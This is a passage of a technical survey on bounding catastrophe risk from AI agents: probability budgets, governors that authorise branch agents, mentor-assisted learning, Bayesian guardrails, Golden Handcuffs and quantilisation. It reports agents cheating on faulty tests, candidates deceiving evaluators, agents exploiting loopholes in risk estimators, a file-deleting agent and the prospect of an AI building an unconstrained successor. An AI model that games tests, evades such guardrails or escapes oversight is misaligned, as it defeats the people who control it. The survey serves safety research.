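To prove this, let C_i be the event that action i causes a catastrophe. Averaging the first condition over all histories gives P(C_i) ≤ E[a_i]. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n actions is at most the sum of the separate chances, so

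P(C_1 or C_2 or … or C_n) ≤ E[a_1] + … + E[a_n] = E[a_1 + … + a_n] ≤ δ.

This holds for every n, so it also holds for a run that never ends.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves the theorem for agents that create other agents. The actions need not be independent, because the proof only adds probabilities. The agent can also adapt its plan as it goes. With δ = 1%, it might take an action with an allowance of 0.4% and then, depending on the result, take either one more with 0.6% or six more with 0.1% each.

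If each catastrophe counts as one unit of harm, the remaining balance is a potential of the kind used for random outcomes, so the expected number of catastrophes is also at most δ.

The first condition is conditional validity. In the earlier example, exactly one of 1,000 actions, in an unknown position, is bound to cause a catastrophe. Each safe action raises the risk of the next, from 1/1,000 for the first action to 1/999 for the second and so on. If the first 999 are safe, the last is certain to cause the catastrophe. Each action's allowance has to rise with its risk, so a total budget of 1% covers nine actions and blocks the tenth.

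Adding the chances of individual failures can overstate the total risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calculates by how much for a planner that limits the chance of breaking any of N constraints and divides that limit among them. If no two failures can happen together, the sum is exact. If failures are independent, a limit of 1% corresponds to a true risk of at least 0.995%. The overstatement is largest when all N failures always happen together, because the true risk is then only 1/N of the limit.

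The same paper explains why equal shares are often a poor choice, using the example of a racing driver whose chance of crashing must stay below 0.1%. The driver should keep well away from the wall on the straights and take the risk at the corner, where driving closer to the wall shortens the path. Control engineers still divide risk this way, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

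### Allowances for an endless run

An agent with no end date needs allowances with a finite sum. One choice is

a_i = δ/(i(i + 1)).

Because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), the sum telescopes, and the first n allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always below δ. With δ = 1%, the first action gets 0.5%, the second 0.17%, the tenth 0.009% and the hundredth about 0.0001%.

However, this schedule may make useful work impossible. If the risk of a useful action cannot be reduced below one in a million, the schedule blocks useful actions from the hundredth onward. Allowing each action a risk of exactly one in a million would permit 10,000 actions, the most any schedule can allow. Risks this small are also hard to establish. The calibration rule in SafeCommit would need about a million past cases with known outcomes to support a figure of one in a million.

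Statisticians have the same problem when they test an endless series of hypotheses and want at most a chance α of ever making a false discovery. In the standard method, alpha-spending, each test gets a share of α. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, study the case where the i-th test's share is proportional to 1/i^q, with q above 1. They prove that, in a simple model, the expected number of true discoveries is finite even if the series never ends and real effects keep appearing. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for the point after which the tests are too strict to find anything.

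For long series, Tian and Ramdas recommend shares that shrink more slowly, such as shares proportional to 1/((i + 1) ln²(i + 1)). With δ = 1%, the hundredth action then gets 2.2 in a million, about twice as much as before, and the 10,000th gets 5.6 in a billion, 56 times as much. But the first 18 actions get slightly less, and if the run is short, much of the budget goes unused.

A finite budget also limits what an agent can learn by trial and error. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run, whatever its environment, has to keep exploring, and so is eventually destroyed or incapacitated if its environment makes that possible. An agent with a probability budget must stop exploring at some point, so it may never learn that a method it avoided was safe.

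### Why surviving does not refill the budget

*Risk contracts*, a 2016 discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a budget of this kind for the risk of human extinction. Each AI would receive part of its creator's budget and pass on part of its own to any AI it built. One critic objected that such a budget refills once a risk has passed without harm. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but on Saturday they know they survived and have their whole future ahead of them again.

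That is true on Saturday, but δ limits the chance of catastrophe over the whole run, as judged at the start. If the ledger restored a budget of 1% after every safe year, the chance of catastrophe over 100 years could reach 63%. A probability ledger therefore must not return an allowance after a safe outcome, even though a harm ledger can return the unused part of a charge once the actual harm is known. Nearly all actions end safely, so a probability ledger that did this would return nearly all allowances, and the agent could continue indefinitely.

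The critic also objected to adding probabilities. The risks of seven rounds of Russian roulette, with a fresh spin each time, add up to 7/6, although the chance of dying is only 72%. A ledger can instead multiply, allowing actions as long as (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)… stays at or above 1 − δ. Multiplying makes little difference when the risks are small. With δ = 1% and a risk of one in a million per action, it allows 10,050 actions instead of 10,000. It is also valid only if the ledger approves each action after the previous one has turned out to be safe. If two actions run at the same time, each with a 50% chance of failing, and exactly one of them is bound to fail, multiplying gives a risk of 75% when the true risk is 100%.

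The proposal's author also estimated how much safety work a chain of AIs would need. Suppose each AI passes half its risk budget to its successor, and each unit of safety work halves the risk. Each generation then needs one more unit of work than the last. If the first needs one unit, 100 generations need 5,050 units in total.

### Risk estimates that selection makes wrong

An agent's behavior can depend strongly on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code could not pass, and forbade them to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Some of the effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had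 seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and cheating on a test is far from a catastrophe. But for the model that did cheat, tests of single agents would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 13. The history used to set an allowance must therefore include what other agents have done and what the agent saw in earlier tasks.

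A risk estimate that is correct on average can also understate the risk of the actions a system selects. In an example by Wang, half of all branches (helper agents working on part of a task) have no risk of catastrophe and the other half have a risk of 2r. A monitor that reports r for every branch is right on average. But if the parent agent can tell the two groups apart and activates only the risky branches, each activated branch has twice the reported risk. With r = 0.1% and δ = 1%, the ledger would allow ten activations, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1.98%.

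This can happen without malice. Branches that can finish their work in an isolated copy of a system never request access to the real one, so the requests come mostly from the difficult cases. The factor can also be much larger than two. If only one branch in 100 is dangerous, with a risk of 10%, the average risk is still 0.1%, but a parent that picks the dangerous branches faces 100 times the reported risk. Filtering at several levels of a tree can make the error worse.

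Selection has caused large errors in practice. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes a drug-discovery dataset on which a statistical method for predicting active compounds was set to be wrong in 1% of cases overall, but was wrong for more than 30% of the compounds it singled out as active. Jin and Ren correct this by judging each selected case only against past cases that the same rule would also have selected. This restores the guaranteed error rate for selected cases, provided that past and new cases come from the same source. They also point out that, without further assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee the rate for every possible set of features. An allowance that is valid given the entire history therefore needs some assumption about how the agent and its surroundings behave.

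### Progressive Risk Vesting

Many of an agent's steps cannot cause a catastrophe, so assigning them part of the allowed probability wastes it. Wang's scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, assigns probability to a branch only when the branch gains the power to do something irreversible. Until then, the branch works in a sandbox, where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible. There it may reason, test code on a copy with no network access, and create more sandboxed branches. These steps use none of the allowed probability, only computing time, which has a separate budget.

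A branch that wants to act outside the sandbox sends a request to a governor, a trusted service that no branch can alter. The governor proceeds as follows:

1. It records who is asking, which branches created the requester, and the exact action.
2. It applies fixed rules, for example on permitted destinations, and refuses or narrows a request that breaks them.
3. It calculates an allowance that is valid given everything known so far, including why the parent picked this branch.
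4. If the balance is too small, it refuses the request or asks for a narrower one.
5. Otherwise, it deducts the allowance and authorises one execution in a single step.

A retry needs a new allowance. An action that a human has approved also needs one, because approval creates a new request and does not bypass the governor. If a branch receives a temporary capability, such as a password that works for an hour, the allowance must cover everything the branch could do with it.

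A parent can also pass its balance down the tree, as long as no branch can copy it. A parent with 0.5% might use 0.1% for its own action and give 0.2% to each of two children. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats Wang's charge as one part of a wider limit, which also requires tracking permissions when agents replace or copy themselves.

Which actions belong in the sandbox depends on the catastrophe. A bank's agent can draft a transfer there, but carrying it out is an activation. If the catastrophe is a leak of private data, even reading the data may be an activation. The theorem does not cover sandbox failures, but an owner who doubts the sandbox can set aside part of δ for the chance that it fails.

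Any plan that fits the budget when branches are charged at creation also fits when they are charged at activation, provided that each branch has the same charge under both rules and that charges made at creation are never returned. The activated branches are a subset of the created ones, so their total charge is no larger than the total for all created branches. Charging at activation also permits plans that create many branches and activate few.

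Wang used a simulation to measure the benefit of charging the risk budget when a candidate is activated instead of when it is created. A parent generates some candidate solutions, with a small penalty for the computing each one uses, and activates the one with the highest score. The budget is 5% and each charge is 1%, so charging at creation allows at most five candidates. With charging at activation, the best number of candidates was 14, and the average value of the result was 5.75% higher than with charging at creation.

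The simulation assumes that a 1% risk allowance is enough for the winner, however many candidates there are. In a real system, a larger search may be more likely to pick a dangerous winner. Suppose each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being harmful and getting the top score by deceiving the test. The parent then activates a harmful candidate 23% of the time with five candidates and 51% with 14. The allowance would have to rise with the number of candidates, which could cancel the benefit.

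### When authorised agents authorise others

An agent with real-world authority may grant authority to others, which may do the same. Wang models this as a branching process, the mathematics used for family trees and epidemics. Each authorised agent causes a catastrophe with probability p and authorises R others on average, all independently. Let x be the chance that a catastrophe happens anywhere in the tree. The tree is safe only if the first agent is safe and so is every branch below it. If the number of agents that each one authorises follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, this gives

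1 − x = (1 − p) · e^(−Rx),

and the total risk is the smallest solution x between 0 and 1. The table shows the solutions for two values of p.

| Agents that each one authorises, on average (R) | Total risk, p = 0.1% | Total risk, p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 0.95% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.45% |
| 1.1 | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| 1.4 | 51.3% | 51.1% |

When R is below one, the tree has 1/(1 − R) authorised agents on average, including the first, and the total risk is about p/(1 − R). With R = 0.5 and p = 0.1%, the tree averages two agents and the total risk is about 0.2%. When R is exactly one, every tree still dies out, but some grow very large. The total risk is then roughly the square root of 2p, or 4.5% for the same p, so reducing p by a factor of 100 reduces the total risk by a factor of only about ten.

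If R is above one, the tree may never die out. With R = 1.4, it has a 51.1% chance of continuing forever, and an endless supply of risky agents makes a catastrophe certain. Making each agent safer therefore cannot bring the total risk below 51.1%. Limiting the number of generations removes this minimum, but the tree can still be large. With R = 1.4 and 20 generations after the first agent, it has about 2,900 authorised agents on average.

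The threshold applies only to branches that gain authority. An agent can create three sandboxed candidates for every authorised branch and stay below the threshold, as long as fewer than a third of the candidates gain authority on average.

A governor that enforces the budget keeps the total risk within δ whatever R is. With δ = 1% and an allowance of 0.1% per activation, it permits at most ten activations. R then determines how soon the budget runs out. The expected number of activations is within this limit only if R is at most 0.9, and even then an unusually large tree can use up the budget early.

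Wang's results come from equations and simulated data and do not estimate how safe any deployed system is. Wang proposes testing the scheme in disposable coding environments and on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, giving each method the same computing limit.

### Defects that all branches share

Real agents do not fail independently, because many use the same model and tools. Suppose that with probability γ all branches share a defect that is certain to cause catastrophe, and that the branching model applies otherwise. The total risk is then γ + (1 − γ)x, where x is the risk under the branching model, so it cannot fall below γ. If γ is 0.5%, p is 0.1% and R is 0.5, the total is about 0.7%, and making each agent safer in other ways can remove only about 0.2 percentage points.

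The probability-budget theorem still holds in this case, but the allowances must include the risk from the defect. The first activation needs an allowance of about 0.6%, made up of 0.5% for the defect and 0.1% for everything else. If it goes well and the defect would have appeared immediately, later activations need only 0.1% each, so a budget of 1% covers five activations in total. If the defect appears only in rare conditions, one safe action does not rule it out, so later allowances must still include it.

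Running the activations at the same time uses more of the risk budget. No outcome is known yet, so each activation needs an allowance of 0.6%, and the budget covers only one. But the true risk of running five at once is just under 1%, because the defect is the same for all of them. The governor can therefore treat the five as a single action with one allowance.

Using different models for different branches helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even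 from different developers.

Shared causes can also make risk estimates too optimistic. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to certify a limit on the error rate of an AI judge that decides whether agents have completed their tasks. One common method treats repeated attempts at the same task as independent. It was supposed to exceed its error limit at most 5% of the time, but on one set of web tasks it did so in 17.5% of resampled cases. The methods with a strict guarantee for data with repeated attempts certified nothing on any of the seven datasets.

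## Agents that ask for help when they are unsure

A ledger of allowances works only if somebody can quantify each action's risk, and often nobody knows beforehand which actions are catastrophic. Most learning systems find out by trying things, but an agent that learns this way would have to cause a catastrophe to discover it, so it needs another source of information. It can ask a mentor, such as a human expert, what to do. Or it can use a prior, a list of theories about the world with a starting probability for each, to calculate how badly an action might go.

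### Why a vanishing average error is not enough

Learning theory measures an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy. The usual guarantee is that average regret tends to zero, but total regret can still grow, often roughly like √T over T steps. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T steps makes 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 63% to 99.996%.

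The usual guarantees ignore this problem because they assume the agent can recover from any error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some researchers reset the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume it can get from any situation to any other. A less obvious form compares the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier errors. An agent that has ruined everything then counts as a success, because no later action could have improved the outcome.

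Without such an assumption, an agent with no outside help can only guess. Suppose it has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If nothing distinguishes them, no rule for choosing can be right more than half the time in both possible arrangements.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its chances at each step. It never observes these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus its own. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the agent's is 97%, the regret is two percentage points.

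An agent can learn from a mentor's answer only if it can apply that answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore make an assumption they call local generalisation. If the agent takes an action that the mentor chose in a different situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than under the mentor's choice for the current situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, reusing the action lowers that chance by at most 0.2 percentage points.

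This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret tends to 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. The result holds even if the situations are random and the agent knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the chance of surviving 450,000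 of them is about one in 77,000.

The positive theorem rules out mentors whose behavior is this irregular. It requires local generalisation and three further conditions:

- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's.
- The class is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner that sees the right answer after every guess. The other is a finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of simplicity, together with a limit on how strongly an opponent can concentrate the situations in any one region.
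- The agent can measure how far a situation is from those it has already asked about.

Under these conditions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tend to zero as T grows. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random now and then, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answer. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The random questions limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance rule limits the risk of each.

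If one number describes a situation, and we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent takes about 100 wrong actions in a run of a million steps. Each carries a risk of about one in 10,000, for a total of 1%. In a run of a billion steps, it takes about 1,000 wrong actions, but the total risk falls to 0.1% because each carries a risk of only one in a million. The risk per wrong action is lower in the longer run because the agent stays closer to situations it has asked about. It asks questions on about 10% of the steps in the shorter run and 3% in the longer one.

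These rates get much worse as situations become more complex. If ten numbers describe each situation, reducing the regret bound tenfold takes a run about 10^21 times as long, and under the formula an agent would ask for help on 72% of the steps in a million-step run. Describing a software agent's situation, with its files, messages and permissions, would probably take far more than ten numbers.

The total risk is also lower for runs that are planned to be longer, because the agent sets its distance rule according to T. It does not fall as a single run goes on. An agent with no end date can restart the algorithm in phases, each twice as long as the last. If one number describes each situation, each phase's bound is about 79% of the previous one, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The bounds for all phases sum to less than five times the first, so the total is finite, as it is for allowances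 that shrink fast enough. The total is small only if the first phase is already long.

### Situations that only look familiar

The theorem allows an opponent to choose each situation after seeing what the agent has done, as long as the class of policies has a finite Littlestone dimension. The opponent is more likely to succeed by making a dangerous situation look close to a safe one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their algorithm relies on perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody knows how to build such a detector.

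Distance measures can mislead even without an opponent. In an example from the same paper, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size would still treat X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as interchangeable. For a coding agent, the paths of a test folder and a live one may differ by a single word. The agent that deleted some 55,550 files had just finished ten repair jobs without trouble, so a simple similarity measure might well not have flagged the eleventh as unusual.

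### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same situations. But an agent that deletes a database will then face different situations from a mentor who kept it. The 2025 paper therefore compares their total rewards when both start from the same point and each follows its own path. It also extends local generalisation to consequences, so that using an answer from a similar situation must lead to nearly the same probabilities for what happens next.

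Suppose the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as the sum of the extra risks, is at most R. The paper proves that if each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor's. In the worst case, an agent that departs from the mentor's path once can lose the reward of every later step. With R = 1% and a million steps, the shortfall is at most about 10,000.

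The total extra risk of catastrophe tends to zero, but the total lost reward can keep growing, even though it is small on average. The bound on lost reward is proportional to T^(3/4) when one number describes each situation, and to T^(21/22) when ten do. An owner who also cares about ordinary losses would still need a harm budget for them.

### Mentors who are wrong, slow or absent

Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so the guarantee is useless if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose each of the mentor's actions has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million steps, the mentor has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding one. An agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe then has a regret of only about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI at all where no such mentor exists.

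An agent could also learn to correct its mentor's answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that buys answers from experts and learns how to adjust them. Its regret bound includes both badly chosen questions and the errors made while the system is learning the corrections. However, it assumes one fixed rule gives the best correction for each expert in every context. An expert whose errors change, or who makes a catastrophic error before the system has learned the rule, would still be dangerous.

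The theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts, so they don't cover slow mentors. If an answer takes an hour, the agent needs something harmless to do in the meantime. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, which earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is good in one familiar situation and that rewards change at a rate of at most L as situations get less familiar.

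They show that an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution doesn't help if every situation is unfamiliar. With L = 1 and 1,000 steps, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one, a single trial might lose 999, while never acting might forgo 1,000. An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. For situations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm makes the average regret tend to zero, but the total again has no fixed limit.

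### The Bayesian harm bound

A Bayesian agent gives each theory about the world a prior weight, then raises the weights of theories that predict its observations well and lowers the others. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights in a guardrail that rejects dangerous actions. The guardrail uses the highest risk estimate from any theory that is still plausible, because averaging the estimates could hide a correct warning from a theory with little weight.

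To decide which theories are plausible, they calculate how far bad luck can reduce the true theory's weight. If the true theory is on the list, one divided by its weight is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its starting value. For example, with δ = 0.05, a true theory that starts at 10% has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.5%.

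The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step. In that case, the highest risk estimate among the kept theories is at least the true risk for every action at every step.

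Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%, and their estimates of an action's risk are 0.1%, 1% and 30%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.3%, so a guardrail that used this average and had a limit of 1% would allow the action. With α = 0.4%, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail keeps all three theories, uses the highest estimate, 30%, and blocks the action.

Because the bound covers all actions at once, an agent can't invalidate it by picking the actions with the lowest estimates. The estimates therefore have the conditional validity that allowances need. If a ledger adds up the highest estimate for each action and stops the agent before the total exceeds 0.5%, and δ is also 0.5%, the chance of catastrophe over the whole run is at most 1%. Without a ledger, the risk still accumulates, because the guardrail limits only the risk of each single action.

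They tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent picks among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories. Any reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, which makes the most profitable actions the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α between these extremes, it did about as well as simple averaging. For δ = 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.005%, where the guardrail is overcautious.

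The most serious objection is that the bound does not hold if the prior leaves out the true theory. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on an internet forum, raises this objection and argues that checking whether the prior includes the true theory means checking that the system understands the world well enough to predict harm, which is the original problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the condition and note that, with independent observations, the weights still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing. This does not restore the bound, because a theory can predict ordinary observations almost perfectly and be wrong about a harm that has never occurred.

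Even a good list of theories can include some that no data can distinguish. For example, one theory may predict when harm happens and another when the system records harm, and the two agree until the recording fails. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

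### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a prior with one or more mentors. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. The real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and estimates that it could lose a great deal.

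A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value, a discounted average of future rewards, is −1 or less. If the agent assigns probability q to every future reward being −L, the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over. If the worst reward the agent could imagine were 0, the same probability would lower the value by at most 0.002, and the agent would hardly change its plans.

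The safety result concerns simple events that have never happened before. An event is simple if a short program can detect from the agent's record that it has just occurred. K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The prior includes theories in which everything continues as before until the event first happens, and every later reward is −L. No observation can count against such a theory until the event happens. Its share of the weight is at least 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, so if L is large enough, the agent expects very low reward from any action that would trigger the event. The agent then chooses another action or, if no other action has a high enough expected reward, a mentor takes over.

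Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that does not depend on the event, the agent's own planning never triggers the event before a mentor does. A larger L extends this protection to later occurrences. For example, if L is 1,000 times the required value, a mentor must cause at least the first 36 occurrences before the agent's planning can cause one.

This protects better against catastrophes that are simple to describe. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, so an elaborate fraud may need an impossibly large value. The protection can also fail once a mentor sets a precedent. Suppose the event is "a command deletes a database", L is 1,000 times the value required for that event, and a mentor deletes 40 old test databases. The agent may now delete databases too, unless L is also large enough for the narrower event "a command deletes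 a live database". If that description is ten bits longer, it requires an L 1,024 times as large, so the chosen L is slightly too small.

The same caution also prevents the agent from doing harmless new things, including achievements beyond anything the mentors can do. The guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in the middle of someone else's work. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these constraints, and that a mentor may be unable to stop it.

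### A finite stock of doubt

If any doubt could hand over control, one might expect the mentors to be in charge most of the time. Ebtekar and Cohen show that takeovers for safety are limited, using a quantity that works like the potentials of amortised analysis. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment and w_t its weight after t steps, and let Φ_t = ln(1/w_t). This is never negative, because a weight cannot exceed 1. Let q_t be the probability the agent gives to a negative reward at the next step. If the true environment never produces negative rewards, then

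q_t + E[Φ_{t+1} | history] ≤ Φ_t.

This is because the agent assigned probability 1 − q_t to a non-negative reward, which has probability 1 in the true environment. The observation is therefore evidence for the true environment, and on average it lowers Φ by at least ln(1/(1 − q_t)), which is at least q_t. This satisfies the condition for random harms, with doubt in place of harm, so the expected sum of the doubts is at most the starting value of Φ, ln(1/w).

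If w is one in a million, the stock is 13.8. The agent can then give a negative reward a probability of 10% on an average of at most 138 steps, however long it runs. For takeovers, Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound of L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor. With L = 999 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1.4 million takeovers. If describing the true environment takes a million bits, the bound is about 69 billion, which is finite but too large to be useful in practice.

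The stock limits doubt, not actual harm. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, so all the doubt is about losses that don't happen. Damage that the rewards don't reflect uses up none of the stock. An owner could use ln(1/w) to estimate how often mentors will have to step in, but not as an upper bound on H_T.

Mentors also take over at random so the agent can learn from them. In the schedule used for the proof, a random takeover starts with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time around step one million, and 26% around step one billion. These takeovers let the agent eventually do about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps.

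### Replacing the ideal predictor with a real one

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) uses a simplified version with a fixed end to examine how much of the agent's safety an approximation would keep.

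Suppose the real predictor's probability for any event, under any policy the agent considers, is within b of the ideal one. To be sure of handing over whenever the ideal agent would, the real agent must raise its threshold by (L + 1)b. With L = 999 and b = 0.1%, the threshold rises from −1 to 0. With b = 0.2%, it rises to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always hands over. A larger L protects against more events but requires a more accurate predictor. Guaranteeing b = 0.1% requires an average prediction error below about 3 millionths of a bit per episode, even if the agent acts exactly as it did in training.

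Low average error can also hide large errors in rare situations. After a history that came up once in 10,000 training episodes, the error can be 10,000 times the average, as in one of Suwandi's examples. A planner may seek out such cases. In another of his examples, an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and the predictor is right about every sequence except one, which random behavior produces about once in a million episodes. The predicted chance of a reward after that sequence is 75%, but the true chance is 25%. Every other sequence has a 50% chance, so the planner picks the one the predictor is wrong about. Bengio and colleagues list a similar open problem, which is that an agent may learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

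Handing over at the right moments does not make the remaining actions safe either. Suwandi describes two equally likely worlds and two actions, where the first action succeeds only in the first world and the second only in the second. The ideal planner rates the actions equally and takes the first. The real planner's predictor rates the second very slightly higher, so the real planner takes that one. Neither planner hands over to the mentor, so in the first world the ideal planner always succeeds and the real one always fails, however small the prediction error.

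## Limiting harm by staying close to a trusted policy

The Bayesian guardrail and the Golden Handcuffs agent both need a list of theories about what might go wrong. Other bounds use a trusted policy instead of a model of harm. A trusted policy is a way of acting that people already know does little harm, such as a careful human's. If an agent's choices stay close enough to those of the trusted policy, its expected harm cannot be much higher, even for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

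### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple version called quantilisation. A q-quantiliser ranks the trusted policy's actions by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her result that a 0.1-quantiliser, which picks from the top 10%, has at most 10 times the trusted policy's expected cost.

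The proof takes a few lines. Let τ(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and h(a) the expected harm of that action. The quantiliser drops all actions outside the best fraction and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so that they add up to 1. Its own probability π(a) is therefore at most τ(a)/q for every action. Since harm is never negative,

Σ π(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ τ(a)h(a).

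If a careful clerk does 2 euros of harm per task on average, a 0.1-quantiliser based on the clerk does at most 20 euros per task on average. It reaches 20 euros when the tenth of the clerk's actions that look best are shortcuts that each do 20 euros of harm, and the other actions do none.

No other method gets more expected usefulness under the same guarantee. All the harm might come from a single action, so a guarantee that covers every kind of harm requires π(a) ≤ τ(a)/q for each action. An agent therefore does best when it gives this maximum probability to the actions that seem most useful. Drawing N options from the trusted policy and taking the best gives a similar guarantee. A harmful option is at most N times as likely to appear among the N draws as in a single draw, so expected harm rises by a factor of at most N.

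The proof assumes that an action does the same harm whoever picks it. If the clerk approves a payment only after phoning the supplier, an agent that approves payments equally often without phoning may do far more harm. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. For example, a trader's deals may do 1,000 euros of harm and 1,500 euros of good on average. A 0.1-quantiliser may do 10,000 euros of harm on average, with no guarantee that it also does more good.

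### One plan or twenty actions

Suppose a task takes 20 actions. If the agent draws whole plans from the trusted policy and picks from the best 10%, expected harm rises at most tenfold. If it instead picks each action from the best 10%, the probability of a particular sequence can rise tenfold at every step, or by a factor of 10^20 in total.

Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. If each action causes harm regardless of the earlier ones, the factor of 10 applies to each term of the sum and therefore to the total. But harm can also come from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent sends 20 messages, choosing between two equally common phrasings for each, and one particular pattern of choices reveals a security code. The trusted policy produces that pattern about once in a million runs. A 0.5-quantiliser can at most double the probability of any single choice, but this is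 enough to make either phrasing certain in each message, so it can leak the code in every run.

To keep the total factor at 10 over 20 separate choices, q must be 0.89, so the agent can discard only the worst 11% of options at each step. With 1,000 actions, it can discard only 0.23%. Choosing whole plans avoids this, but somebody has to compare the plans, including how each would respond to different results, before the agent has seen any results. The trusted policy's own harm also accumulates, so a factor of 10 does not limit the total harm from an endless run.

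### Setting the cap from data

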